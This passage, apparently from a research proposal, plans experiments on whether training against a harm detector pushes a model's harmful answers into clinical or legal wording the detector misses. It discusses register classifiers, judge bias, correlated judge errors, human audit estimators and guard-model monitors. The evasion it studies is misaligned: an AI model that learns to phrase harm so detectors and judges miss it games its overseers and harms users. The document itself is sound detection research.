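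Harmful answers become rare as training succeeds, so the test set has to be large. With 2,000 harmful prompts and eight answers to each, the example above would give 160 harmful clinical answers before training, 320 after run A and 128 after run B. That is enough to tell the two patterns apart, even allowing for similarity among answers to the same prompt.

Two seeds per condition are too few. In the ten runs by Lee and colleagues listed earlier, the change in gate-pass rate had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across seeds. If the clinical share of harm varies as much, detecting a 15-point difference between two conditions takes about ten seeds per condition. Lee and colleagues also report that checkpoints from one run often differed more than the conditions did at a single checkpoint, which is a reason to average over several checkpoints. Forty runs is a lot of training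 for an academic group, but using small models and a judge as cheap as Jev would limit the cost.

The researchers should choose the registers, topics and thresholds in advance, unlike Lee and colleagues, who separated out the health prompts only after seeing the results.

### Three ways to measure register

Reinhart and colleagues counted features from a list of 67 that Biber combined into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved text, such as conversation, to informational text. Others measure how narrative or how openly persuasive a text is. The free software pybiber counts the features.

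Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used the features to measure the distance between two sets of texts. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only when both sets have the same distribution of features. With 600 texts per set, two samples of human writing from one register differed by at most about 0.0025, and all seven models they tested differed from human writing by more than that. They suggest tracking the distance during instruction tuning. A drift experiment would compare a model's answers before and after training, since the models already differ from people. The distance would show how far the style had moved, and the six dimensions would show in which direction.

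In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied Biber's method to 16 leading models in English and Czech, focusing on how base models differ from instruction-tuned ones. Such comparisons help show how ordinary tuning changes a model's writing on each of Biber's dimensions.

Researchers can count Biber's features without judging harm or labelling anything, and readers can see which features changed. But none of the six dimensions is "clinical", and the counts are stable only for texts of 400 tokens or more. Training against Jev left Llama's average answer to ordinary instructions well below that length, so most answers would be too short to analyse individually. Researchers could join several answers on one topic, and cut the answers from before training to the same length so that shorter answers aren't mistaken for a change of register.

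A register classifier assigns each text to a category, which gives the shares used in the passed-harm formula. Existing classifiers use broad categories. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes a widely used training set of nearly 50,000 web texts in eight main registers, including narrative, opinion, how-to and interactive discussion. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) uses a multilingual classifier with 25 finer classes. This classifier's average F1 was 66% in languages it was not trained on.

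None of the eight main registers is a clinical note or a legal brief, so a drift experiment would need its own classifier. Training it on the paired texts would stop it from inferring register from topic, because every topic would appear in every register. It would still make errors, and people disagree about register too. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), agreement between annotators before discussion was 78% (as an F1 score) on French web texts and 84% on Swedish ones.

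Human labels are slow to collect, but people can recognise when an answer mixes registers, such as a story that breaks into a dosing table, where a classifier would force it into one category. The annotators shouldn't know which run or stage of training an answer comes from, or what the classifier decided. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in text took about 50% longer when they couldn't see a model's labels, and agreement fell slightly. The team went back to showing the labels. The extra time is worth it in a drift experiment, because annotators who see the classifier's label may repeat its mistakes.

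The best method is probably to run a classifier on every answer, have people label a sample, and use Biber's features as a check independent of both. If the classifier labels more answers as clinical but their grammar hasn't changed, it may be responding only to medical vocabulary.

### When the reference judge has the same blind spot

Measuring harm is harder than measuring register, because the reference judge may miss the same answers as the detector that supplies the reward. Suppose that in run A the reference judge catches 60% of harmful clinical answers at the start but only 25% at the end, because the model has learned wording that both the judge and the detector miss. Measured clinical harm could then fall from 0.6% to 0.5% while true clinical harm doubled from 1% to 2%.

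Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a false trend of this kind in 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used second-person words at least four times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Labeling errors can create or reverse a trend when their rate depends on some feature of the text, but can only shrink it when their rate is the same everywhere.

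High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent, could produce a slope anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level on the same comments. The standard correction for known error rates made Haiku's trend worse by more than doubling it. That correction assumes that error rates are the same in every part of the data, and a register gap breaks that assumption too. A reference judge therefore needs its own test on the paired texts, even if it has a good overall score on a public benchmark.

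The wording of a judge's instructions is another source of error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Among prompts with the same structure and framing, it still varied by up to 20.1 points. Zhang collected no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

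Most of this variation came from copyright, a quarter of the benchmark, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, and not at all for harassment. Prompt wording is therefore a smaller problem for most of the harms that matter here, although four points is still large compared with a rise in clinical harm from 1% to 2%. Using one fixed prompt removes any error that is the same before and after training, but not an error that depends on register, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with several prompts and report the range.

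### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to have another model rewrite every answer in plain wording before the judge reads it. If the rewrites are faithful, differences in register can't affect the judge. The paired texts can test this directly, because the rewritten versions should all have the same miss rate as the plain one. But a rewriter that softens language, as GPT-4o-mini did, could hide harm in every register. Lai's result also suggests that rewriting won't help where content rather than style causes the gap.

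Plain rewriting is safer as a measurement tool than as part of the reward. The trained model can exploit a rewriter inside the reward, for instance by writing harmful answers that the rewriter tends to clean up. Including the rewriter would also add a rewriting call for every answer to a harmful prompt.

A second judge is easier to add, and it was a second reference judge that revealed the possible escape under WildGuard. But two judges are worth less than two independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent as

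k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, two of them are worth 1.4, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in another panel, which made ten judges worth about 3.5.

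Choosing judges that differ from each other helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate, so the best judges are the most likely to fail together. Judges of different kinds aren't necessarily independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's errors overlapped with those of language models, and so did those of a second vendor's decision model. For a drift experiment, the most useful pair of judges has different register gaps on the paired texts, regardless of who made the judges.

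Human audit is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and a modest number of labels can correct a judge's estimate for a very large set of answers. Yue and Vance let a labeller's scores guide which comments people read, while keeping the probability of choosing each comment known. A standard estimator of this type, applied to N answers, is

harm rate = (1/N) · [ Σ over all answers f + Σ over audited answers (z − f)/π ],

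where f is the judge's prediction for an answer, z is the human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and π is the probability with which the audit selected that answer. The second sum corrects the judge's errors, and the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, so long as every answer has some chance of selection. In Yue and Vance's simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

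The audit should cover answers from the start and end of training, separately for each register, and must include answers that every judge passed. It also needs reliable labels. The two annotators in Lee and colleagues' audit agreed so little about harm that a larger sample with the same instructions would only estimate one annotator's opinion more precisely. Pharmacists or nurses should label the clinical answers, and a third person should settle disagreements.

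An operator could also look for changes without new labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on a guard model's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm when probable errors become more common. In each of 100 simulated runs, Llama Guard 3 checked traffic with a gradually increasing share of requests from kinds of harm missing from the probes' training data. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, typically when these requests reached 11.5% of the traffic.

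That is useful for a live service but less so for this experiment, where clinical harm might grow from 1% to 2% of answers. The monitor needs access to the guard's activations, and it can't detect changes that leave its count of probable errors the same. Its probes also learned from GPT-5 Nano's labels, so they could misjudge the same registers that GPT-5 Nano does. During training, researchers could at most use such a monitor to decide when to run an extra audit.

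### Results that would confirm or refute drift

Comparing the test runs with the balanced-detector runs would settle most cases. Harm here means the audited estimate, not a judge's raw count.

| Clinical harm in the test runs | Clinical harm with the balanced detector | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises above its starting level | Falls or stays level | The register gap causes migration |
| Rises above its starting level | Rises by as much | Drift occurs, but the gap isn't the cause |
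| Falls more slowly than plain harm | Falls as fast as plain harm | The gap causes selection, not migration |
| Falls as fast as plain harm | Falls as fast as plain harm | No drift among harmful answers |

The rise would confirm the explanation only if it held across seeds, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and within individual topics. If the explanation is right, the model should also move most toward the register with the largest detection gap in the paired texts. If a detector misses more harm in clinical wording than in plain wording, but catches harm in legal wording as often as in plain wording, a move toward legal prose would count against the explanation.

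A finding of no drift would be convincing only if the runs with the enlarged gap did show drift. Otherwise the training may have been too short to cause it, or the measurements too noisy to detect it. Even then, the finding would apply only to that detector, model size and form of reward. Lee and colleagues found escape with Jev's yes-or-no verdicts but not with its probabilities, so a null result with one form of reward is weak evidence about the other.

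The answers to harmless prompts need a separate conclusion. If they become more clinical in the test runs but not in the controls, the detector has changed how the model writes, which users may dislike, but it hasn't hidden any harm. The change could still be an early sign of a similar shift in harmful answers, because harmless answers are plentiful and would reveal a small shift long before anyone had collected enough harmful ones.
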